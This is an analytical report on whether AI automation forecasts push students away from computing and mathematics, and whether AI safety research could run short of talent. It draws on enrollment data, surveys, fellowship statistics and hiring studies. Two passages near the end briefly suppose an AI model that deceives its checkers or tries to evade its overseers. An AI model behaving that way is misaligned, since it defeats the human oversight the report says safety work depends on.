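The students wanted 853 francs more a month, or 12.2 percent of a typical salary, to accept a risk of replacement 20 percentage points higher. They wanted only 113 francs more to use AI for an extra 20 percent of their tasks. When the replacement risk stayed the same, they preferred to use AI more and would have given up 101 francs a month to do so. That preference disappeared when the risk also rose. Girls were more averse than boys to both replacement risk and AI use, and wanted 187 francs to accept more AI use, compared with 49 for boys.

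Students avoid jobs that they expect AI to take over, rather than AI itself. A high exposure score may therefore discourage some who would have enjoyed working with the technology.

The adolescents' aversion was about a third as strong as adults'. Gschwendt and colleagues put the comparable figure from the earlier experiment at 34 percent of the median wage for a 20-point risk. Teenagers may be less averse because they have more time to adjust and have invested less in any occupation. The narrow range of salaries may also have lowered their answers. The researchers say they did not aim to predict career choices. Their students also received an exact risk and had no reason to doubt it. Outside an experiment, students must guess the risk from conflicting forecasts, so each forecast should influence them less.

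Forecasts can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2023), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that most saw digital technology as a major threat to employment, while about a quarter worried about their own prospects. Giving a random subset of respondents a summary of research on automation and jobs reduced their concerns. The effect depended on their prior beliefs, and this result is about worry, which often changes more easily than career plans.

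### What American students say and what they study

*How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, cites a Lumina Foundation–Gallup poll in which 42 percent of bachelor's degree students in the United States said they had reconsidered their choice of degree because of AI. Another 16 percent said they had already changed their field of study. The poll did not ask which way they had moved, so it would count both a student who left computing for nursing and one who left history for computing.

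EIG scored each group of degrees for AI exposure, based on the jobs that young graduates with those degrees held before generative AI, and sorted the groups into five bands. Enrollment in the most exposed band was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computing enrollment had fallen, but growth in other exposed subjects, such as engineering and business, more than made up for it. The most exposed degrees also lead to the highest pay, which EIG gives as part of the reason students still choose them.

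*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 2026 analysis by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that seemed to find the opposite. The bank scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI would displace their graduates. Enrollment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, while health care and engineering majors grew by about 3 percent on average. Goldman found no relationship between risk and enrollment before 2024–25.

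The two figures conflict mostly because they cover different periods. EIG's headline figure covers eight years that include the computing boom, while Goldman's covers a single year after the boom. For example, a subject with 100,000 students in 2017, 160,000 in 2024 and 145,000 in 2025 would have grown by 45 percent over the whole period but shrunk by 9 percent in the last year.

The exposure scores also differ. EIG's score counts both tasks that AI could speed up and tasks it could take over, which places engineering among the most exposed degrees. Goldman's score is meant to capture displacement, and Goldman's analysts contrasted growing engineering programs with shrinking computing ones. Goldman also looked at individual majors, while EIG used 39 broad groups, so growth in one major can mask a decline in another in the same group.

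The two analyses nearly agree for the latest year. EIG also plotted the change from 2024 to 2025 against exposure, and the more exposed degrees grew more slowly. The slope was −17.17, apparently with a standard error of 8.97, so the result is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. EIG plays this down and doubts that the next year's data will show students leaving exposed degrees. Computing, a single large subject, accounts for much of the pattern in both analyses.

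### How far computing has fallen

Computing enrollment at four-year colleges is falling faster, according to data from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrollment records from almost all US colleges. In fall 2025 it fell by 8.1 percent, to about 606,000, while graduate computing enrollment fell by 14.0 percent, to about 190,000 (*The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*, 2026). In fall 2026 computing enrollment fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs (*Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6 percent that fall, and enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 percent.

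Press coverage of the October report said graduate computing enrollment fell 27 percent over two years, but the yearly declines of 14.0 and 10.4 percent compound to about 23 percent. The report covers only colleges that reported in every year, so its figures may not match the final count for 2025.

These totals understate the change among new students, because most enrolled students chose their major earlier. Suppose a subject has four classes of 100 students and nobody drops out of it. For the total to fall by 8.1 percent and then 12.4 percent, the entering class would have to shrink from 100 to 68 and then to 54. Some existing students have surely left, so the true fall in entrants is probably smaller, but it can be steep at individual colleges. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in computer science and only 34 juniors. At the University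 of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computing undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later.

Students who start in computing are also more likely to leave college. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), 85.0 percent of bachelor's students who entered computer science in fall 2024 were still in college a year later, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields. The rate in engineering was 93.1 percent.

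### Forecasts, or the job market itself

Students had many reasons to leave computing that were unrelated to forecasts. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) report in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that about 7.1 percent of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed, and that graduates in philosophy and art history are now more likely than they are to have jobs. Job advertisements for software developers on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The record classes that enrolled during the boom then graduated into a weaker market, as happens in a cobweb cycle.

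Young workers have fared worse in other exposed occupations too. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Steele and Cruz cite research on four countries in which remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does, since new employees are harder to train at a distance. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI can do. For a student choosing a major, the cause matters less than the fact that last year's graduates are struggling.

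Computing enrollment at four-year colleges has fallen by about a fifth in two years, roughly what past behavior would predict from the fall in hiring alone. If demand for new computing graduates has fallen by about 19 percent, Conzelmann and colleagues' elasticity of 1.3 implies that the number of computing degrees will eventually fall by a quarter. The comparison is crude, because an employment gap is not the same as a fall in job advertisements, but it leaves no large drop in enrollment that only forecasts could explain.

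The better argument that forecasts mattered is that students may have responded to the job market faster than usual. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman, noted that students have usually taken a few years to respond, partly because they need to see how older students fare. Mei thinks the current shift may be faster because AI is so much in the news. But job advertisements had been falling for more than two years before enrollment began to fall, so the delay was not unusually short.

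The dates also limit how much particular predictions can explain. *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026) reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent. Most of the 2026 graduates would have picked their major by spring 2024, a year before Amodei's prediction and only a few months after Huang's. Carleton's small junior class, by contrast, chose majors in the year after Amodei's prediction, when news of jobless computing graduates was also at its height.

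Engineering ranks high on EIG's measure of AI exposure, yet it kept growing while computing shrank. This suggests that students were not simply avoiding fields with high exposure scores. They may have noticed that engineers were still finding work, or judged that AI would be able to write programs sooner than it could design bridges.

A drop in international students may explain part of the fall in graduate computing enrollment. International graduate enrollment across all fields fell by 5.9 percent in fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges*. The State Department had stopped scheduling student visa interviews for several weeks that spring. Most full-time graduate students in US computing programs come from abroad. If their share is 70 percent and the number of American students held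 steady, a 20 percent drop in international students would account for the entire 14 percent fall. A drop that large is possible, but it would be more than three times the drop across all fields, so the loss of international students is probably only part of the explanation. In September 2025 the government also announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee came too late to affect that fall's enrollment but may have deterred students in 2026.

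Other fields lost graduate students too. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports National Science Foundation figures showing that the number of new full-time graduate students across all science, engineering and health programs fell by about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability, new limits on federal graduate loans and uncertainty about AI as possible explanations for the drop in master's enrollment. The loan limits took effect in July 2026, so they cannot explain the larger fall the year before.

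None of this helps explain the undergraduate figures. International undergraduate enrollment rose by 3.2 percent in fall 2025, while computing lost more than 50,000 students at four-year colleges. The likely causes of that loss are the job market and what students have heard about AI, and the evidence suggests that the job market had the larger effect.

### Where the students are going instead

Part of the fall in computing enrollment is relabeling. Data science and data analytics received their own federal codes, separate from computing's, in 2020, and by fall 2025 they had nearly 80,000 students. A student who picks data science over computer science counts as a loss to computing but may end up in a similar job. The National Student Clearinghouse interprets the figures as a move toward practical technical programs. But relabeling cannot explain most of the fall, because computing lost about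 53,000 undergraduates and 31,000 graduate students in that one year, more than all the students data science had gained since 2020.

The federal classification counts new degrees in artificial intelligence as computing degrees, so a student who switches from computer science to AI should not reduce the computing total if the college uses the AI code. The total is falling despite these new programs. Meanwhile, students in other subjects want to learn some computing alongside their own field, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026).

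The growth of data science is hard to explain if students are following exposure scores. Goldman puts statistics and decision sciences among the majors with the highest risk of displacement, and Steele and Cruz's measure ranks business intelligence analysts near the top. Many students seem to seek safety by moving closer to AI.

*Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (Farooqi, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 undergraduate and master's computing students at the University of Toronto. Thirteen had been put off careers in software engineering or development, mostly because they expected AI to take the entry-level jobs. Several thought AI research and specialties such as quantum computing were more secure. One student chose to concentrate on AI only because the field was growing, and others were considering graduate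 school for the first time.

The Toronto sample is small, and students who answer a flyer about AI and job anxiety are probably more anxious than most. Even so, few wanted to leave computing. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 3.2 to the statement that they had considered leaving their field because of AI, and 4.8 to the statement that they had learned new skills or wanted to. One student explained a change of plan by citing news that big technology companies were replacing developers with AI. Such news is a prediction about future jobs as well as a report on current ones.

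In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, during which AI systems had solved some of the field's best-known problems. Universities do not change their hiring that quickly, so these mathematicians were reacting to what they had seen AI do and what they expected to follow. Almost all of them responded before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds more results.

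People who have spent years training in mathematics may be the least likely to act on such a feeling. The survey recorded expectations rather than actual departures, and people who answer a survey about AI may feel more strongly about it than their colleagues do. If many do leave, the first sign should appear in the applications for doctoral programs and postdoctoral posts that universities receive over the winter of 2026–27.

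AI research is an obvious choice for people leaving mathematics, and computing students see it as a safer field. Two of the graduate students in Toronto who planned to work in AI were uneasy about that plan. One expected the field to become crowded as everyone else chose it too, and the other feared being laid off even after getting a job at a large company.

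## Whether forecasts could starve AI safety research of talent

AI safety research recruits heavily from computing and mathematics, and students in both have heard gloomy forecasts about what AI will do to their careers. If the forecasts keep enough of them away, the result could be talent starvation, a lasting shortfall of entrants. The argument that this could happen to AI safety has five steps:

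1. Forecasts that AI will soon do most programming and research reach the people most likely to become safety researchers.
2. Many of those people avoid computing degrees, doctorates or safety research itself.
3. Safety organizations depend on these people and cannot easily recruit elsewhere.
4. Training takes years, so a shortage lasts long after employers notice it.
5. Higher pay does not close the gap. Safety research is largely what economists call a public good, because it protects people whether or not they pay for it. Few customers will buy it, so the money comes mainly from donors and a few AI companies.

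The forecasts have certainly reached these people. The other steps are less certain, and much depends on how many recruits the field needs.

### How many people work on AI safety

By the most detailed public count, about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2022, and another 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In a 2025 recount, there were about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The compiler listed safety organizations and used their staff pages and publications to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety.

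Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. It had 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a staff member estimated 18. It had 25 people at a Cambridge research center where perhaps a quarter do relevant work, and it included one organization twice. The largest omission is probably the many university researchers who study safety without belonging to a safety organization. The recount also raised the estimates for earlier years, and one reader inferred that the current total could be 50 to 100 percent too low. If so, some of the apparent growth since 2022 may come from better counting.

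No comparable figure exists for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in the field and listed a reliable headcount among the most important missing facts. If the field kept growing at the rates in the 2025 count, about 21 percent a year for technical work and 30 percent for the rest, it would now have roughly 1,400 people. Correcting for the suspected undercount would raise the estimate to between 2,100 and 2,800.

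A field of that size, growing by 25 percent a year, needs perhaps 350 to 700 new people annually, plus replacements for those who leave. US four-year colleges still have about 530,000 undergraduates in computing. If a quarter graduate each year, about 1 in 200 of those graduates could fill all the field's new jobs, so the total number of computing students is very unlikely to limit the field. A shortage would have to come from the much smaller group who can do this work and want to.

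### Whether forecasts repel recruits or attract them

The weak job market probably explains more of the recent fall in computing enrollment than forecasts do. Many students who fear for programming jobs also want to move closer to AI.

Mathematicians have had a similar reaction. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, most respondents felt less likely to stay in the field. One wrote that the main change they were considering was a move into AI safety, depending on how worrying the risk of human extinction came to seem and whether one more person could make a difference. Another planned to continue with mathematics until forced out, and a third was considering studying something more applied. Three comments can't show how many mathematicians will move, but they do show that the AI progress pushing people out of one field can give them a reason to enter another.

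A forecast that AI will soon do research better than people may deter someone from becoming a researcher, but it may also convince the same person that dangerous AI is closer than it seemed and that safety work is urgent. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a case of the second effect. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and public attention to AI risk rose further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

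Applications to one fellowship program suggest growing interest among people who could do AI safety research. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact with one another, received 240 applications for 14 doctoral fellowships, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. That was 35 percent more applications than the year before, while graduate computing enrollment in the United States was falling. This is only modest evidence, because 2026 was the program's second year and more students would have heard of it.

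In recent interviews, professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other fields also described trying to move into AI safety, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to do so. Some cited fear of catastrophe as a reason, and several thought layoffs in government and technology were adding to the number of applicants. One safety organization reported 670 applications for a single post.

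These figures show that the people coming in have more than replaced any who left, at least in number. They don't show how many people forecasts have deterred, because those people never applied. To find them, researchers would have to survey students who had considered safety research but chosen something else, and ask what changed their minds.

### Whether a smaller intake would leave places empty

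Many junior researchers enter the field through fellowships, paid programs in which they work with an experienced mentor for a few months. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the entire field in the 2025 count. Many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026, when the program first screened out people who clearly did not meet its minimum standard. It then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and let the best apply to particular teams of mentors. Each team ranked the applicants it wanted, and those at the top received offers.

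The table below shows what would have happened if 18 percent fewer people had applied at every stage. US undergraduate computing enrollment fell by about that much over the past two years.

| Stage | Applicants in summer 2026 | After an 18% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,806 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 659 |
| Ranked by at least one team | 189 | 155 |
| Places offered | 126 | 126 |

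Candidates whom mentors wanted would still have filled every place. Even the group that mentors ranked would have had to shrink by a third before there were more offers than candidates, and mentors may have wanted others too but stopped ranking once they had enough names.

The strongest applicants may be the first to leave, because they have the best alternatives. But an 18 percent fall in applicants would leave places empty only if ranked applicants were about twice as likely to drop out as everyone else. This seems unlikely, because people who reach the last stage of a long selection process are presumably among the most committed.

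Low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus somewhat, since one person can apply to many programs. If everyone applies to ten programs and each accepts 3 percent, there are three places for every ten people. Losing 18 percent of the applicants would leave about eight people for those three places. That is still a comfortable surplus compared with emergency medicine, which had 1.3 applicants per training post before its applications fell by a quarter.

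A fall in computing enrollment would also take time to affect the fellowships. Students who decided against computing in fall 2025 would not have graduated until about 2029. Many programs do not require a computing degree. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programs that take people from outside the usual hiring channels, and most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. The map leaves out programs that are closed to outsiders, so it cannot show how common such requirements are across the field.

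The best evidence on the other side is Zurek's finding that quite a few fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, including several in policy, where too few applicants may meet the basic requirements. These programs would shrink further if they lost suitable applicants. One with 50 places and 40 suitable applicants would have 33 fellows after losing 18 percent of them. But Zurek also thinks that programs turn away good people, because reviewers with thousands of applications spend little time on each and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. If that is right, some programs could fill their places by choosing more carefully or accepting a little more risk.

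### What employers cannot find

Fellowships are temporary, so fellows need jobs afterward. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 would add about 1,600 to 2,000 people to a field that probably has room for only a few hundred more each year. The number of new entrants is probably lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship and Zurek doubts that other programs do as well as MATS. Even so, many of this year's fellows are likely to have trouble finding a job.

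In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders to find out why organizations that report a shortage hire so few of these people. They said that the main constraint in technical work was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each one can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organizations look for people who can work alone from the start. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire takes up the time of the few people able to supervise. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that hiring managers want people who can lead their own projects. Both reports summarize impressions and come from organizations that train people for the field, but their findings match what employers advertise.

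AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers every job that eight safety organizations listed on their own hiring systems on June 17, 2026. Of the 69 openings, about four (6 percent) were early-career jobs, meaning that the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or the description asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and it leaves out the many jobs that organizations fill without advertising. Those jobs tend to go to people with connections, so newcomers' actual prospects may be worse.

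Other employers describe shortages that have little to do with how many students choose computing. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes 2025), a survey of 38 leaders of safety organizations, found that the hardest people to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. Several respondents thought that one to three years of relevant work plus a short course or fellowship was enough preparation for jobs outside technical research.

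Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyzed advertisements for safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. About a third listed software engineering or information security among the main skills. At the AI companies, nearly half listed information security. Among leadership jobs across the field, only 8.6 percent listed research. A long decline in computing graduates would therefore affect security teams at AI companies more than policy groups or the management of nonprofits.

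Forecasts about AI cannot have caused today's shortage of senior people. Someone with eight years of research experience in 2026 started in about 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when the field had at most a few hundred members. Rapid growth from a small base is enough to explain the shortage. MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows a year would need nearly 1,700 mentorships, or about 560 mentors if each took part in three rounds a year. That is almost as many people as the 2025 count found in all of technical safety research, so most programs must provide far less supervision than MATS does.

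### The field's own shortage forecasts

Safety organizations have told people for years that the field needs them. The large number of junior applicants suggests that many listened, although we cannot separate the effect of these appeals from that of growing public concern about AI.

In a February debate, *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), participants discussed why strong candidates still struggled to find jobs. One saw a mismatch between telling people that the world needs them to work on AI and having too few jobs for even half of the good people who want to. Another argued that if the problems were as urgent as 80,000 Hours claims, organizations would be hiring as fast as technology companies did during the pandemic and training capable people who were not yet a perfect fit.

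The complaint resembles what happened to American scientists in the early 1990s, except that the shortage of senior safety researchers is probably real, unlike the one the National Science Foundation forecast. The mistake was describing it as a general lack of people, which attracted beginners whom nobody had time to supervise. Lists of particular jobs that are hard to fill, like the one Conor Barnes compiled, are more useful to someone choosing a career than a general appeal.

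The disappointed applicants may deter more people from entering the field than any forecast about automation. If hundreds of fellows spend a year looking for work and give up, younger students will hear about it, and the number of applicants could drop just as organizations gain enough supervisors to hire them, as in an ordinary cobweb cycle.

### Whether money can close the gap

High pay has not yet solved AI safety's talent shortage. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants to make the 35-person team many times larger and can raise the money, but cannot find enough suitable people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview.

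This makes the fifth step of the starvation argument partly right, but for the wrong reason. Pay has risen and donors are willing to fund it, but higher salaries cannot quickly produce people with years of experience. They mostly move those people from one employer to another. AI companies compete for the same people, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as the companies draw professors and students out of universities, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what they build. Researchers who join a company's safety team are still doing safety research, so the loss falls mainly on universities, governments and independent evaluators. That loss would happen even without forecasts about AI and jobs.

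New laws may increase the need for independent evaluators faster than they can be trained. Irwin (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring auditors to check large AI developers against their own safety promises (*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). A Massachusetts bill would go further, requiring yearly audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Supporters of these rules told Irwin that too few people have the right skills, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Such laws weaken the public-good problem, because they require companies to undergo checks that nobody would otherwise have to buy. But they could also worsen the shortage even as more people enter the field.

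Donations to AI safety are limited by a shortage of grantmakers. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year but still leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to examine them. Zurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. AI companies also pay for training. OpenAI is running a pilot fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027, and Anthropic has a fellows program whose members have studied how one AI model can pass its traits to another through seemingly unrelated data.

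A few organizations pay for most of the training, so the field depends on what a few people believe about the future. If they concluded that AI would soon do most safety research, they could fund computing power instead of fellowships, and there would be fewer places no matter how many students applied. Some mathematicians fear something similar. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoctoral researcher and AI services costing a twentieth as much. There is no sign yet that safety funders are making this choice. MATS, for example, is expanding, and its announcement for autumn 2026 describes a move to three rounds a year.

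### How much of the work AI will do

A funder who expected AI to do much of the research could be right. If the need for people falls as fast as the number of entrants, the field will not run short of talent. MATS's interviewees already saw large changes, and some teams at AI companies said their working methods had completely changed in three years. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years.

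MATS divides researchers into types according to what they contribute. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an established line of research, and in late 2025 employers still wanted them most. "Connectors" come up with new lines of research, and most of the technical organizations expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. "Amplifiers" manage projects and people, or turn research into policy, and demand for them was growing too.

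AI could do most of the work on each project without reducing the number of people the field needs. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work on a typical study. An organization that runs the same number of studies then needs only a fifth of its staff. If it runs five times as many because each one takes less labor, it still needs everyone. The second outcome is plausible for safety research, because each new AI system raises more questions than researchers have time to answer.

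The remaining 20 percent would be different work, such as choosing which questions matter, noticing when a result is too good to be true, and explaining findings to governments. People would also have to check the AI systems doing the research. A deceptive model is unreliable for judging whether models are deceptive, so people, or simpler systems that people understand well, must do at least some of the checking. According to the MATS interviews, experienced engineers are much better at this than beginners, who often accept poor AI-written code. Automation may therefore reduce the need for juniors while increasing the need for the skills that juniors used to learn by doing the work.

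These expectations are themselves forecasts. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the broad direction had been right.

### Whether a doctorate still pays

For most jobs in the field, the training lag is short. A MATS fellowship in autumn 2026 lasts ten weeks, and someone with experience elsewhere may need little more. Research leaders take longer to develop. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate is the best way to train them, but not the best preparation for most roles. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who started a doctorate in Germany and left, argues against one but accepts that it can be right for some people.

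Much of the disagreement is about when AI will be able to do a senior researcher's work. People in the field call their estimates of this date "timelines". A doctorate that starts in fall 2027 will typically end in 2032 or later, and if AI has taken over the research by then, the student will have spent the most important years in training.

A simple calculation shows how the decision depends on the date. Suppose someone who takes a job now does 1 unit of useful work a year for five years and 2 units a year after that. Suppose a doctoral student does half a unit a year for five years, because doctoral research has some value, and 3 units a year afterward. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

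| Years until human research stops being useful | Total from taking a job now | Total from doing a doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 25 | 32.5 |

On these assumptions, the doctorate is the better choice only if useful human research lasts more than seven and a half years. If it lasts three years, the doctorate comes out 1.5 units behind the job, and if it lasts 15, the doctorate comes out 7.5 units ahead. Because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, someone unsure which of these two periods to expect should take the job only if the three-year period seems more than 83 percent likely.

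The strongest reply is that a year of work counts for more if powerful AI is close, because few people are working on the problem and companies are making decisions that will be hard to reverse. If work in the three-year case is worth four times as much, the loss from the doctorate rises from 1.5 units to 6, and the threshold drops from 83 percent to about 56 percent. Reasonable estimates can easily fall on either side of that.

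There is also an argument for planning as if time were short even when it may not be. Someone who takes a job now can start a doctorate in 2030 if progress slows, but a doctoral student cannot recover the lost years if progress is fast. This is true but incomplete, because people with jobs and families do not often return to graduate school. A doctoral student can also leave early, and a master's degree takes only a year or two. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, recommends at least applying, since missing one winter's deadline delays the start by a year. It was written partly for people who had just finished a fellowship, had no firm plans and faced a very competitive job market.

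Skipping a doctorate may be sensible for one person who expects powerful AI within a few years. But if everyone who cares about AI safety does so and the forecast is wrong by a decade, the field will lack research leaders in the 2030s. Safety research is unusually exposed to this risk because concern about near-term AI is often what attracts people to it. This is also the clearest way a forecast, rather than the job market, could deprive the field of something it needs. There is little evidence that this is happening. The case for doing a doctorate mentions that people in the safety community were often surprised to learn that its author was doing one, but this is only an anecdote, and the rising number of applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests the opposite.

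### Who will be senior in 2032

Suppose the field has 1,400 people now, grows by 25 percent a year and needs one person in five to be senior. By 2032 it will have about 5,300 people and need nearly 1,100 senior ones. If being senior requires six years in the field, all of them must already be working in it, and three in four of the people now in the field would have to stay and be senior by then. Even at 15 percent growth, nearly half would. The field is therefore likely to be short of senior people in 2032 whatever students decide this year, unless it grows slowly, AI reduces the need for them, or experienced people arrive from elsewhere.

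Today's juniors are the obvious source of experienced researchers, but they need jobs to gain that experience. Training a beginner takes supervisors' time, and a rival may get the benefit when that person moves on, so every organization has a reason to let others do the training. The expectation that AI will soon replace juniors is another reason. If employers cut junior hiring early and AI takes longer than forecast, they will create a missing generation, much like the one in anesthesiology after 1994. Employers' beliefs about AI would then have caused the shortage, even though students still wanted the jobs.

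University researchers are a much larger reserve. One analysis used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 through mid-2026. It found 2,328 on AI safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and most of this growth came from outside the dedicated safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the analysts' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check did, about 16 percent. That is a minimum, because the analysts looked only for organizations they already knew about and could miss credits late in a paper.

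These outside researchers cover some topics much more than others. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Only nine were about control, which means limiting the harm a model could do if it were trying to evade its overseers. Researchers publish a lot of safety work outside conferences, so the imbalance may be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, the dedicated organizations may remain the main source of people for the subjects that matter only if AI becomes dangerous.

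A decline in computing students would also do the most damage at universities. Safety organizations can hire physicists or self-taught programmers, but university laboratories depend on graduate students, and graduate computing enrollment has fallen for two years in a row. The enrollment figures combine master's and doctoral students, so we can't tell from them whether the number of future researchers is falling. If it is, university safety research could shrink in some years, even while fellowships continue to turn people away.

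People who change careers could help soonest, since they already have the judgment that takes years to develop, but they have trouble getting into the field. Hiring managers who have spent their careers in AI safety often find it hard to assess experience in government or industry. Some applicants in the recent interviews had spent hundreds of hours on courses and applications, and one went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. According to Zurek, employers think they must choose between juniors who share the field's concerns and seniors who do not. Learning to recognize senior candidates who do share them would take an organization months, while a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will still be in training when 2032 begins.
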